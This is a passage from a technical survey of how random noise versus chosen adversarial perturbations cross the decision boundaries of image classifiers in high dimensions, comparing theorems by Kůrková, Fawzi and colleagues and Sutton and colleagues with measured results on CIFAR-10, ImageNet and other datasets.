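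The same rule appears in the two theorems. Kůrková's exponent is −½(ε√n/δ)², and the logarithm of (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2) is close to that when δ is much larger than ε. As δ falls below ε√n, the magnitude of the exponent grows as the square of the ratio ε√n/δ. The crossing probability is 0.159 at δ = ε√n, about 0.0013 at a third of that radius, and below 10⁻²³ at a tenth. When δ is larger than ε√n, the probability rises slowly because it cannot exceed one half, and it is 0.46 at δ = 10ε√n.

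In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this rule for linear classifiers with explicit constants. Let δ be the largest noise radius at which at most a share ρ of perturbations on the sphere cross, with ρ below 1/12. Then

ε√n / √(2 ln(2/ρ)) ≤ δ ≤ ε√n / √(1 − 12ρ)

For ρ = 1%, the radius lies between 0.31·ε√n and 1.07·ε√n, or between 17ε and 59ε in 3,072 dimensions. The √n scaling is certain, but the upper limit is more than three times the lower one.

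### The noise radius for a chosen share of crossings

The normal approximation closes most of that gap. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which proposes training classifiers to withstand all but a small share of perturbations, asks how far from the centre a plane must lie to cut off a share ρ of a ball. For ρ above zero and up to one half, the distance is

ε ≈ (δ/√n) · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)

with a relative error that vanishes as n grows. Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ, for example 2.33 when ρ is 1%. Solving for the noise radius gives

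δ ≈ ε√n / Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)

| Share of samples that cross | δ/ε for n = 3,072 | δ/ε for n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 126 |
| One in a million | 11.7 | 82 |

No radius gives a share of one half, since Φ⁻¹(½) is zero and the required radius is infinite.

The plane must lie at least δ from the input to rule out every crossing. If one crossing in a million is allowed, a distance of 0.086δ is enough in 3,072 dimensions. For any fixed share of crossings above zero, the necessary distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the dimension n grows, but for a share of exactly zero it stays at δ. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* describes this difference as a phase transition.

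Someone who wants a guaranteed limit instead of an approximation can invert the bound of Sutton and colleagues. The crossing probability is certain to be at most ρ as long as

δ ≤ ε / √(1 − (2ρ)^(2/n))

For ρ = 1% and n = 3,072 the right-hand side is 19.8ε, against a true value of about 23.8ε.

Fawzi and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, which have exactly flat boundaries, on images of unit length. They measured the average distance to the boundary and the average radius at which 1% of random perturbations changed the label. For handwritten fours and fives, with 784 pixels, these were 0.08 and 0.97, a ratio of 12.1; the formula predicts √784/2.33, or 12.0. For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, they were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of 23.5; the formula predicts 23.8. Agreement this close is partly luck, because the distances have only one significant digit, and the formula must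 hold for a linear classifier anyway. But the comparison does confirm that 500 samples per radius, the number used here, are enough to measure a 1% share.

### Why ball, sphere and Gaussian noise agree

Noise drawn from a ball and noise drawn from its surface have nearly the same crossing probability because almost all of the ball's volume is near the surface. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* quantifies this with an outer shell of thickness δ·ln(n)/n, which holds all but about 1/n of the volume. In 3,072 dimensions, the outermost 0.26% of the radius contains all but about 0.03% of the ball. The probabilities still differ slightly because the ball in n dimensions gives the same crossing probability as the surface of a ball of the same radius in n + 2 dimensions. Moving the noise from the ball to its surface therefore multiplies the crossing probability by about 1/(1 − ε²/δ²), which is 4/3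 at δ = 2ε and 1.01 at δ = 10ε.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate looks the same from every direction, so its component toward the plane is also normal with standard deviation σ. The crossing probability is therefore exactly

Φ(−ε/σ)

and n does not appear. The noise has a typical length of σ√n. If we set this equal to δ, then σ = δ/√n and the probability becomes Φ(−√n·ε/δ), the normal approximation for the ball. In other words, the normal column of the first table is the exact answer for Gaussian noise of the same typical length.

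The lengths of Gaussian perturbations vary by only about 1.3% in 3,072 dimensions. This variation has no visible effect on the chance of crossing at δ = 50ε. At δ = 10ε, Gaussian noise crosses about 9% more often than noise in the ball, and at δ = 2ε it crosses about 10²⁵ times as often. A perturbation in the ball can't be longer than δ, so one that goes half of δ toward the plane must be shorter than usual in the other directions, and few are. A Gaussian perturbation can go that far and keep its usual length in the other directions, which makes it about 12% longer than normal. The three kinds of noise differ substantially only where all of the crossing probabilities are far too small to observe.

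Sutton and colleagues extend the argument to noise drawn uniformly from a cube, with each coordinate between −a and a, because its length is also nearly constant. Nearly constant length is not quite enough, however, because the crossing probability also depends on how the plane is oriented relative to the cube. If the plane is perpendicular to a single pixel's axis, the noise can cross it only when a exceeds ε. In 3,072 dimensions, this requires a typical length above 32ε, so noise with a typical length of 10ε has zero probability of crossing. If the direction toward the plane is spread over many pixels, the noise's component in that direction is a sum of many small independent terms, and the normal approximation works again.

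### What the formula assumes

The first assumption is that the boundary is a single plane. Kůrková relaxes it for shallow networks that add up the outputs of N perceptrons, each with its own plane. A perturbation that crosses none of the planes leaves the output unchanged, so the crossing probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate planes. If ε is the distance to the nearest plane, that sum is at most N·exp(−nε²/(2δ²)). In 3,072 dimensions, at δ = 10ε, this bound is below 1 as long as N is below about 4.7 million. The bound does not cover boundaries that curve toward the input, and the networks that Sutton and colleagues tested changed labels under noise far more often than they would with a single plane at the measured distance.

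The noise must also have no preferred direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, work out what happens otherwise. For Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations between the coordinates, only the spread of the noise along the direction toward the plane counts. If the total variance is 1, the ratio of noise size to boundary distance at a given share of crossings is of order

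1 / √(λ₁²c₁² + … + λₙ²cₙ²)

where λᵢ² is the variance of the noise along its ith principal direction and cᵢ is the component of the unit vector toward the plane in that direction. When all the variances equal 1/n, the ratio is √n and the earlier rule returns. Franceschi and colleagues expect the same order for a typical plane even when the variances differ. But if all the noise lies along the line toward the plane, the ratio is of order 1, and Gaussian noise of typical length 2ε crosses with probability 0.31 instead of 10⁻¹⁶⁹. Clipping pixels back to the permitted brightness range also gives noise a preferred direction, because it can push a bright pixel only down and a dark one only up. Sutton and colleagues avoided this by clipping their images for display but not for classification.

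Exponential decay in n requires ε/δ to stay fixed, or at least not to shrink too fast, as n grows. Noise of fixed size per coordinate breaks this condition because its length δ grows as √n. A boundary that moves closer to the data also breaks it, as in an example from Sutton and colleagues. Two classes fill the two halves of a unit ball, and the boundary is the plane between them. A typical input is only about 1/√n from the plane, and noise of fixed radius δ moves it toward or away from the plane by about δ/√n. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so as n grows, the crossing probability averaged over inputs tends to arctan(δ)/π, which is one quarter at δ = 1.

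## The view that high dimension protects classifiers from random noise

For 1% of random noise to cross a flat boundary, the noise must be about 24 times as long as the worst-case perturbation in 3,072 dimensions, and about 167 times as long in 150,528. This is reassuring if the concern is grain from a camera sensor rather than sabotage. Even when an image lies so close to the boundary that an invisible change could relabel it, ordinary noise will almost never do so. The protection needs no special training, and it improves as images get larger, provided the boundary distance ε does not shrink.

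### Linear classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues argued this for linear classifiers in 2015, proving that noise tolerance is of order √n times the average boundary distance. They also proved that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, its average boundary distance is at most half the distance between the two class averages, regardless of how the classifier was trained.

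In the toy images of vertical and horizontal lines, only the small brightness shift a separates the class averages, so a√n is the largest boundary distance a linear classifier without errors can have. The classifier that adds up the pixels reaches this limit. Fawzi and colleagues increase the image size while setting a to 0.1/√n, which keeps the boundary distance at 0.1. The noise radius at which 1% of perturbations cross the boundary still grows, so the classifier becomes safer against random noise but not against a chosen perturbation. For images of 50 by 50 pixels, this radius is at least 15 times the boundary distance by their theorem and about 21.5 times by the normal approximation.

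Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries as well as linear ones, though their noise theorem doesn't cover the curved boundaries. On the digits, the ratio of noise radius to boundary distance was 11.3 for the quadratic machine and 10.5 for the cubic one, compared with 12.0 for a flat boundary. On aeroplanes and cars, the ratios were about 24 and 22, compared with 23.8 for a flat boundary. Rounding could put these last two ratios off by a sixth. Even so, the √n advantage remained when the boundary was moderately curved.

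### Worst-case perturbations in a random subspace

In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear classifiers and to what they call semi-random noise, which is between random and worst-case noise. It is the shortest perturbation that changes the label within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. When m = n, this is the worst-case perturbation, and when m = 1, the search is along a single random line.

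For a flat boundary the calculation is short. Let ν be the unit vector pointing from the input straight toward the plane. Inside the subspace, the quickest way to the plane is along the projection of ν onto the subspace. If that projection has length c, a step of length t along it brings the input tc closer to the plane, so the shortest crossing perturbation has length ε/c. Choosing the subspace at random is equivalent to fixing the subspace and choosing ν at random, so c² is the sum of m squared coordinates of a random unit vector. All n squares add up to 1, so m of them add up to m/n on average, and

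shortest crossing perturbation in the subspace ≈ ε√(n/m)

This is accurate for large m. At m = 250, the theorem guarantees, with 90% probability, that the true length is between 0.90 and 1.13 times this value. The spread is much wider for m = 1, because a random line may run almost parallel to the plane. In high dimensions, 90% of random lines meet the plane at a distance between about 0.5 and 16 times ε√n.

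A random line reaches the plane within a distance δ exactly when its direction lies in the spherical cap with cos θ = ε/δ or in the opposite cap, so the chance is twice the cap's share of the sphere. That chance rises very quickly as the search covers more dimensions. The figures below are for n = 3,072 and perturbations of length 10ε.

| Dimensions of the random subspace | Chance that it contains a crossing perturbation of length 10ε |
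|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 31 | 0.48 |
| 60 | above 0.999 |

High dimension protects classifiers from purely random noise, but the protection disappears once someone can choose the noise freely within 2% of the dimensions, even if those dimensions are picked at random. Fawzi and colleagues drew both conclusions and warned that classifiers remain vulnerable to noise that is "mostly random and only mildly adversarial".

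### The curvature condition

To deal with nonlinear boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. Let R be the smallest such radius over the whole boundary. For a plane R is infinite. The theorem requires

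R ≥ 5ζ · (n/m) · ε

where ζ is a number above 1 that depends on m and on how much risk of failure one accepts. Under this condition, curvature lowers the flat-boundary limits on the length of the shortest crossing perturbation by at most 12.5% and raises them by at most 45%.

The factor n/m comes from the perturbation's motion parallel to the plane. With m = 1, a perturbation that reaches the plane typically has a length of about ε√n, nearly all of it parallel to the plane. Over that distance, a sphere of radius R curves away from its tangent plane by about nε²/(2R). This gap is small compared with ε only if R is much larger than nε/2, which is about 1,500ε in 3,072 dimensions.

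The formal condition is stricter. For the guarantee to hold with 80% probability in 3,072 dimensions, R must be at least about 1,200ε when m = 31 and about 17 million ε when m = 1. The second figure is so large because the theorem must cover lines nearly parallel to the boundary. So for purely random noise, the theorem establishes the √n rule only for boundaries that are almost perfectly flat.

The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, and only to classes whose boundary is reasonably close. This matters because the overall decision boundary has sharp corners wherever three classes meet, even for a linear classifier.

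### What the networks did

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/m) rule on four trained networks: two versions of the small convolutional network LeNet, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace, searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation inside it, and divided its length by √(n/m) times the length of the shortest one found without restriction. A ratio of 1 means the rule holds exactly. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this ratio.

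| Network and images | m = n/4 | m = n/16 | m = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

A perfectly flat boundary would give a value a little above 1 in the last column, because the average of 1/c is a little more than √(n/m). The value would be about 1.11 for MNIST, 1.02 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for ImageNet. All four networks come within 8% of the value for their dataset.

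But the table stops at m = n/100. For ImageNet, that is still a worst-case search over about 1,500 dimensions, with perturbations about ten times as long as ε. Purely random noise (m = 1) would have to be about 388ε long, and the paper reports no comparable averages for it. The evidence for that case is one image, on which the noise needed to fool VGG-F was plainly visible, and drawings of the boundary in two-dimensional slices. The boundary looks nearly straight in the VGG-F slice, but the drawing extends only to 150ε.

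The semi-random half of the result has stronger support. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", scattered over an image at different sizes. The subspace had one dimension for every 228 of the image, so by the √(n/m) rule a perturbation in it has to be about 15 times as long as ε. The one they found was still invisible, and it changed the classifier's label from "potflower" to "pineapple". *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a similar attack on ImageNet classifiers, called SimBA. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that SimBA needs to change as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), which sets up a similar experiment with a fresh random subspace for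 each image, notes that specific subspaces are likely to give higher success rates than random ones.

### A theorem for networks with creases

The 2016 theorem does not formally apply to most modern networks because it assumes a smooth boundary. The boundary of a network of rectified linear units (a ReLU network) is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. At a crease, no ball fits on the narrower side, so R is zero and the curvature condition fails. Kůrková's 2026 theorem does not require a smooth boundary and uses the flat pieces directly.

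Each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a plane. As long as none of them switches, the first layer's outputs are linear functions of the input, so each unit in the second layer also switches at a plane. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. The inputs that share a given input's on-off pattern therefore form a convex region around it with at most N flat faces, where N is the number of units in the network, including the final unit that decides between two classes. All inputs in this region get the same label.

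Noise can change the label only by leaving the region. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest face of any region. Each of the N planes is then at least a away, so the same sum of cap bounds applies as for shallow networks:

crossing probability ≤ N · exp(−a²n/(2δ²))

The number of regions may grow exponentially with N, but the noise starts in only one of them, so the bound includes only that region's faces. The bound does not depend on how the units are arranged in layers.

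If a is fixed, the network's size hardly matters. The bound is below 1 when

δ < a · √(n / (2 ln N))

In 3,072 dimensions this allows noise up to 12.9a for a network with 10,000 units, and up to 10.5a for one with a million. Kůrková concludes that robustness to noise grows exponentially with n at almost all inputs, as long as N grows no faster than some power of n.

Kůrková also writes that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but this seems too cautious for plain convolutional layers. Such a layer applies the same few weights at every position of the image, which is a special case of the weights the theorem allows. The argument then works if N counts every filter at every position. VGG-19 has about 15 million units by that count, and the bound is below 1 for noise shorter than about 67a.

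### How far away the nearest face is

The theorem's weakness is that a is not the boundary distance ε. Most faces separate two regions with the same label, and crossing them changes only the formula the network uses to compute its scores. So the nearest face can be much closer than the nearest change of label.

Hanin and Rolnick studied almost exactly this distance in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). They proved that in a randomly initialized network, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by N. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, to test accuracies between 95% and 98%, and measured the distance at 10,000 random points. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, and points from the training or test images gave similar results. We would expect this if the distances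 from an input to the units' switching planes were roughly independent, since the smallest of N such distances is of order 1/N. Kůrková's a can't be larger than this distance, because it also includes faces where a unit switches without affecting the output.

One of the networks that Hanin and Rolnick illustrate has three hidden layers of 64 units, so N is about 192 and a is at most about 0.008 on average. With n = 784, Kůrková's bound is below 1 only for noise shorter than about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 0.0024 per pixel, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. In the 2013 MNIST experiment, the attacks that fooled a similar kind of network were about 1.7 long, which is more than 200 times this value of a and far longer than the noise the theorem covers.

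A larger network makes matters worse, contrary to the formula's mild-looking dependence on N. If a is about 1.5/N, the bound is below 1 only when

N · √(2 ln N) < 1.5 · √n / δ

For noise of length 1, this limits the network to 17 units when n = 784. If the same constant held for ImageNet-sized inputs, the limit would be about 180 units. N would have to grow more slowly than √n for the bound to be useful at a fixed noise radius, so Kůrková's condition of polynomial growth is not enough. This argument therefore does not establish that networks of ordinary size are protected from noise. They may well be protected, since the theorem gives only an upper bound, which is loose because it counts faces that do not change the label and treats all N planes as though they were as close as the nearest one.

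One remark in the paper also needs correcting. Kůrková writes that growing dimension fails to protect inputs within a distance of order 1/n of a face. Setting the bound equal to 1 gives a much wider unprotected zone,

a ≈ δ · √(2 ln N / n)

With n = 3,072, N = 10,000 and δ = 1, this is 0.077, while 1/n is 0.0003. A tighter bound would not remove the difference, because the zone cannot be narrower than order 1/√n. An input at distance δ/√n from a single plane between two classes has a 16% chance of crossing it, however large n becomes.

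These limits matter for Kůrková's support for the first half of the 2013 conjecture, that fooling inputs have extremely low probability, because that support assumes that a stays fixed as n grows. The refutation of the second half, that fooling inputs are dense, still holds for ReLU networks. It requires only that a is positive, which is true for almost every input in any dimension because the faces together have zero volume. But the refutation matters little in practice, because a fooling input at a distance of 0.01 from every image would be just as troublesome as a dense set of them.

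### Asking for correctness on most noise

If random noise almost never points in the dangerous directions, a classifier might not need to be right in all of them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* trains classifiers to meet this looser requirement. An input passes if the classifier labels it correctly for all but at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations within the noise radius, where ρ is a chosen tolerance such as 1%. Training aims to minimize the number of inputs that fail. At ρ = 0, the requirement is in practice the worst-case one.

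The paper works out the cost in a simple model. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction, centred at μ and −μ, and the classifier is a plane. An input on the correct side of the plane fails if the cap beyond the plane holds more than a share ρ of the noise ball, which happens when the input is closer to the plane than

v = δ · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √n

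For two equally common classes, the best plane lies halfway between the centres, at a distance ‖μ‖ from each, and the share of inputs that fail is Φ(v − ‖μ‖). The worst-case requirement replaces v with the full radius δ, so the share becomes Φ(δ − ‖μ‖). In one example, ‖μ‖ = 2, δ = 1 and n = 3,072.

| Requirement | Distance needed from the plane | Inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without noise | 0 | 2.3% |
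| Correct on 99% of the noise | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| Correct on all but one perturbation in a million | 0.086 | 2.8% |
| Correct on every perturbation | 1 | 15.9% |

As n grows, the second and third rows approach the first, while the last row stays at 15.9%. In 100 dimensions the second row would be 3.8%.

With equally common classes, the same plane is best under every requirement, so the differences in the table come from the stricter test rather than a worse classifier. Robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy when one class is more common. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, the most accurate plane moves toward the rarer class and misclassifies 1.22% of inputs without noise. The plane that is best against every perturbation lies twice as far from the midpoint and misclassifies 1.92% of inputs without noise. The plane that is best for 99% of the noise again misclassifies 1.22%, so using the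 cap quantile v removes nearly all the loss of accuracy in this case.

The method trains neural networks by drawing random perturbations of each image and reducing the average loss over the worst fraction of them. The CIFAR-10 results below cover random noise of up to 8/255 in each coordinate, with 100 samples per image, and an attack under the same limit. DALE is the adversarial training method that did best against the attack.

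| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Images correct on at least 99% of noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

In the middle column, the method beats adversarial training by more than five percentage points, mainly because adversarial training had already lost nearly ten points on images without noise. Adding noise changes almost none of the labels that DALE's network gets right.

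The objection, shown in the last column, is that an attacker chooses a perturbation rather than sampling one at random. Passing the 99% test in 3,072 dimensions guarantees only that a flat boundary is at least 0.042δ away, so a chosen perturbation may need only one twenty-fourth of the noise radius to change the decision. An attacker confined to 31 random dimensions would typically need about 0.42δ. No tolerance above zero closes the gap in high dimensions, because the boundary distance required to pass the test shrinks relative to δ in proportion to 1/√n. This makes the test easier to pass but a weaker guarantee against a chosen perturbation.

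For this reason the approach suits noise that nobody controls, and its proponents have not presented it as a replacement for worst-case defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) places it between two chapters on adversarial training. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes probabilistic robustness as a "practical complement" to worst-case robustness, and includes adversarial training in its comparisons because earlier studies had rarely done so. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) tries to combine the two by giving extreme perturbations less weight during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its method did better under random noise than the six earlier methods it was compared with, four of them standard forms of adversarial training, but lost some accuracy under attack.

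## The view that random testing misses weaknesses an attacker can find

Because random noise rarely pushes an input across the decision boundary, a classifier can tolerate sensor noise, but testing it with random noise is also unlikely to reveal its weaknesses. Sutton and colleagues therefore read the cap bound as a warning. A classifier can appear stable after any feasible number of noisy trials, even though a much smaller perturbation chosen by an attacker would change its decision.

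Sutton and colleagues distinguish two meanings of stability. A classifier is deterministically stable at an input if no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. It is stable with confidence υ if a random perturbation within that radius leaves the label unchanged with probability at least υ. In high dimensions, a classifier can be stable with υ extremely close to 1 at an input where it is not deterministically stable.

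### Data in two overlapping balls

The calculation for one input does not show whether an accurate classifier would have such inputs everywhere. Sutton and colleagues answer this with a simple model in which two classes of data fill two unit balls whose centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. Each centre is at distance ε from the plane, and by concentration of measure, most data points are also at a distance of about ε.

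If ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely. In two dimensions, with ε = 0.05, the classifier would mislabel 47% of the points. In high dimensions it is nearly perfect, because the mislabelled points of each class fill only a cap of its ball, with cos θ = ε. The half-ball bound then gives their Theorem 4:

share mislabelled ≤ ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2)

The constant A allows each class to have a non-uniform density, as long as it nowhere exceeds A times the uniform density on the class's ball. This condition is restrictive in high dimensions, although Sutton and colleagues call it mild. At n = 3,072, data spread evenly through a smaller ball of radius 0.9 with the same centre would need A to be about 10¹⁴⁰. That would make the bound useless, even though the classifier would make fewer errors than before. A more general version of the theorems drops the condition, but its bounds depend on how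 much of the data lies near the boundary.

Theorem 5 concerns attacks. An attack of length L fails only on points more than L from the plane. These points form a cap on the far side of the ball, cut off by a plane at distance L − ε from the centre, so for L between ε and 1 + ε

share safe from attack ≤ ½A(1 − (L − ε)²)^(n/2)

At L = 2ε, this bound is the same as the one in Theorem 4. Concentration of measure therefore makes the classifier both accurate and vulnerable, because it gathers the data on the correct side of the plane but close to it.

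For noise of radius δ, Theorem 6 combines two caps. Choose any distance t between 0 and ε. If the noise causes an error, either the data point was within t of the plane or the noise moved it at least t toward the plane. The first event puts the point in a cap of the data ball, cut off at distance ε − t from the centre, and the second puts the perturbation in a cap of the noise ball with cos θ = t/δ. Setting t = εδ/(1 + δ) makes the two bounds equal, and their sum is

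share mislabelled after noise ≤ A(1 − ε²/(1 + δ)²)^(n/2)

Theorem 8 explains why one attack can work on many inputs. Suppose a perturbation pushes one point past the plane by more than γ. It also carries another point of the same class across, unless that point started more than γ farther back. This cannot happen if both points began within γ/2 of their typical distance from the plane, and cap bounds limit how often either one did not. The chance that every such perturbation works on both points is at least

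(1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))²

With uniform data, γ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, this is 95.8%, while the true figure is about 99.996%. An attacker can also easily find the shared direction, because the gradient of this classifier's training loss with respect to the input points directly toward the plane.

Sutton and colleagues add that random noise is very unlikely to restore an attacked image's correct classification, though this depends on how far past the decision boundary the attack moved the image. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of radius 0.5 almost never returns an input to the correct side of a flat boundary if the input is 0.1 past it, but does so 13% of the time if the input is only 0.01 past it. If the attack stops exactly on the boundary, noise moves the input back to the correct side half the time.

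### How loose the model's bounds are

For uniform data, the model's error rates are easy to approximate directly. A data point's position along the line between the centres is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, and the noise adds an independent movement with standard deviation δ/√n. Hence

share mislabelled after noise ≈ Φ(−ε√n / √(1 + δ²))

The table compares this approximation with the theorems for ε = 0.05.

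| Share of data | Bound, n = 3,072 | Approximate value, n = 3,072 | Bound, n = 10,000 | Approximate value, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled without noise | 1.07% | 0.28% | 0.00018% | 0.00003% |
| Safe from every attack of length 0.1 | 1.07% | 0.28% | 0.00018% | 0.00003% |
| Mislabelled after noise of radius 0.5 | 18% | 0.66% | 0.39% | 0.0004% |
| Mislabelled after noise of radius 2.5 | 73% | 15% | 36% | 3.2% |

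Sutton and colleagues plot the case in the last row, where the noise radius is 50 times ε, and describe the chance of a changed label as very small in high dimensions. This is true in 150,528 dimensions, where the chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, but not at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. There ε√n is 2.8, so noise of radius 2.5 is close to the threshold where label changes become common, and a tester would expect to find an error within about seven noisy inputs.

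In the row for radius 0.5, noise of ten times ε carries a typical point across the plane about once in 70 million tries. But the error rate averaged over the data is 0.66%, because a few points lie much nearer the plane and 0.28% are on the wrong side before any noise is added. Testing a whole dataset with noise therefore exposes the weakest inputs but reveals almost nothing about the typical one. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin between the data and the boundary hides the vulnerability, because noise easily crosses the boundary in their half-balls model when the margin is zero.

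### Two thousand noisy copies per image

Sutton and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks, using CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and six classes from a German collection of traffic signs. They trained a separate convolutional network to distinguish each pair of classes they studied. For ImageNet, they tested two existing networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, on 20,480 images and counted a switch to any other class as a change.

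For each correctly labelled image, they computed the direction in which the network's loss grew fastest, tried 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction, and recorded the shortest that changed the label. Where this attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the recorded length. They counted an image as susceptible to noise if at least one of the 2,000 changed its label.

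The table shows results on test images, except for ImageNet, where the results are on validation images. For the three small-image datasets, each figure is the median over pairs of classes next to each other in the dataset's list. The shares in the noise rows are calculated only over images on which the attack succeeded.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
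|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Attack succeeds | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Noise at 2 times the attack length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Noise at 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | – | – |
| Noise at 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

On ImageNet, random noise one, two or five times as long as the attack changed almost no labels, so Sutton and colleagues did not report those rates in detail.

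With noise five times as long as the attack, 2,000 random tries per image found the weakness in about 3% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. With noise ten times as long, they found it in about 40%. These figures are medians across tasks, and the results varied widely. At ten times the attack length, random noise found the weakness in 6.4% of images when the task was telling deer from dogs and 45% when it was telling ships from trucks.

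Even when random testing finds a weakness, few of the noisy copies get a different label. For one picture of a cat, the attack had length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long changed the label. For one picture of an aeroplane, where the attack had length 0.39, only four of 2,000 did.

### The rates against the flat-boundary formula

Sutton and colleagues do not compare these rates with those a flat boundary would produce. For a flat boundary, at ten times the boundary distance in 3,072 dimensions, their bound is about 10⁻⁷ per noisy copy and the exact probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. With 2,000 copies of each image, about one image in 37,000 should change its label, but 40% did.

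The measured distance may be too large, because an attack that follows one straight line gives only an upper limit on ε, as Sutton and colleagues point out. If the crossing probability is the same for every image, it has to be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per copy for 40.57% of images to change at least once in 2,000 tries. A flat boundary has that crossing probability when ε/δ is 0.063. The formula would therefore match the result at ten times the attack length if the true boundary distance were about 0.63 of the measured one.

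The same correction fails when the random noise is five times as long as the attack. It predicts that the classifier's decision will change on about three images in a billion, but the decision changed on 2.57% of images. If the decision boundary is flat, the error in the measured distance must therefore vary from image to image.

Testing 2,000 noisy copies of an image works almost like checking whether its distance from the decision boundary is below a threshold. In 3,072 dimensions, the test has a 99.6% chance of detecting a flat boundary at distance 0.05δ, a 50% chance at 0.061δ and a 10% chance at 0.07δ. The share of images for which at least one copy changes the decision is therefore roughly the share whose true distance is below 0.061δ. The table's last column gives this threshold as a fraction of the measured distance.

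| Test | Observed share of images that change | Predicted share at the measured distance | True ÷ measured distance for an even chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 times | 0.17% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹¹ | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 times | 2.57% | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 times | 40.57% | 0.003% | 0.61 |
| ResNet50, 10 times | 2.5% | 6 × 10⁻³²⁸ | 0.087 |
| VGG19, 10 times | 1.4% | 6 × 10⁻³²⁸ | 0.087 |

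If this view is right, the attack on CIFAR-10 found perturbations at least 1.6 times as long as necessary for about 41% of the images, more than three times as long for about 2.6%, and more than eight times as long for about 0.17%. Such a simple attack could plausibly make errors of this kind, but confirming them would take a stronger attack on the same images. A boundary that curves toward the input would also raise the rates at which random noise changes the decision.

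The measured distance to the boundary was certainly too large for a few images. Their label changed when the noise was as short as the attack or shorter, and no perturbation shorter than ε can change the label, whatever the boundary's shape. These images made up at most 0.26% of the vulnerable test images in a CIFAR-10 task and 1.84% in one traffic-sign task. One cause is that the 256 lengths are about 0.02 apart, so an image 0.001 from the boundary would have a measured distance of at least 0.02.

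For ImageNet, the formula underestimates the crossing rate by more than 300 orders of magnitude. With noise at ten times the measured distance, it gives each noisy copy a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³³¹ of crossing a flat boundary. The discrepancy disappears if the measured distance was at least 11 times the true distance for one or two images in a hundred. Many of these could be images whose top two classes are almost tied, since even the smallest attack length tried would be much longer than their distance from the boundary. The higher dimension would also explain why ImageNet's rates are so much lower than CIFAR-10's. In 3,072 dimensions, noise at ten times the measured distance detects a boundary at 0.61 of that distance, but in 150,528 dimensions the boundary must be seven times closer than that.

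For Fashion-MNIST, n is also uncertain. Its pictures have 784 pixels, but Sutton and colleagues copied each brightness value into three colour channels, giving 2,352 input values. If the noise has 784 independent coordinates, the formula predicts that noise at ten times the attack length changes the classifier's decision on about 99% of images. If it has 2,352, the formula predicts about 0.1%. The observed 57% lies between the two.

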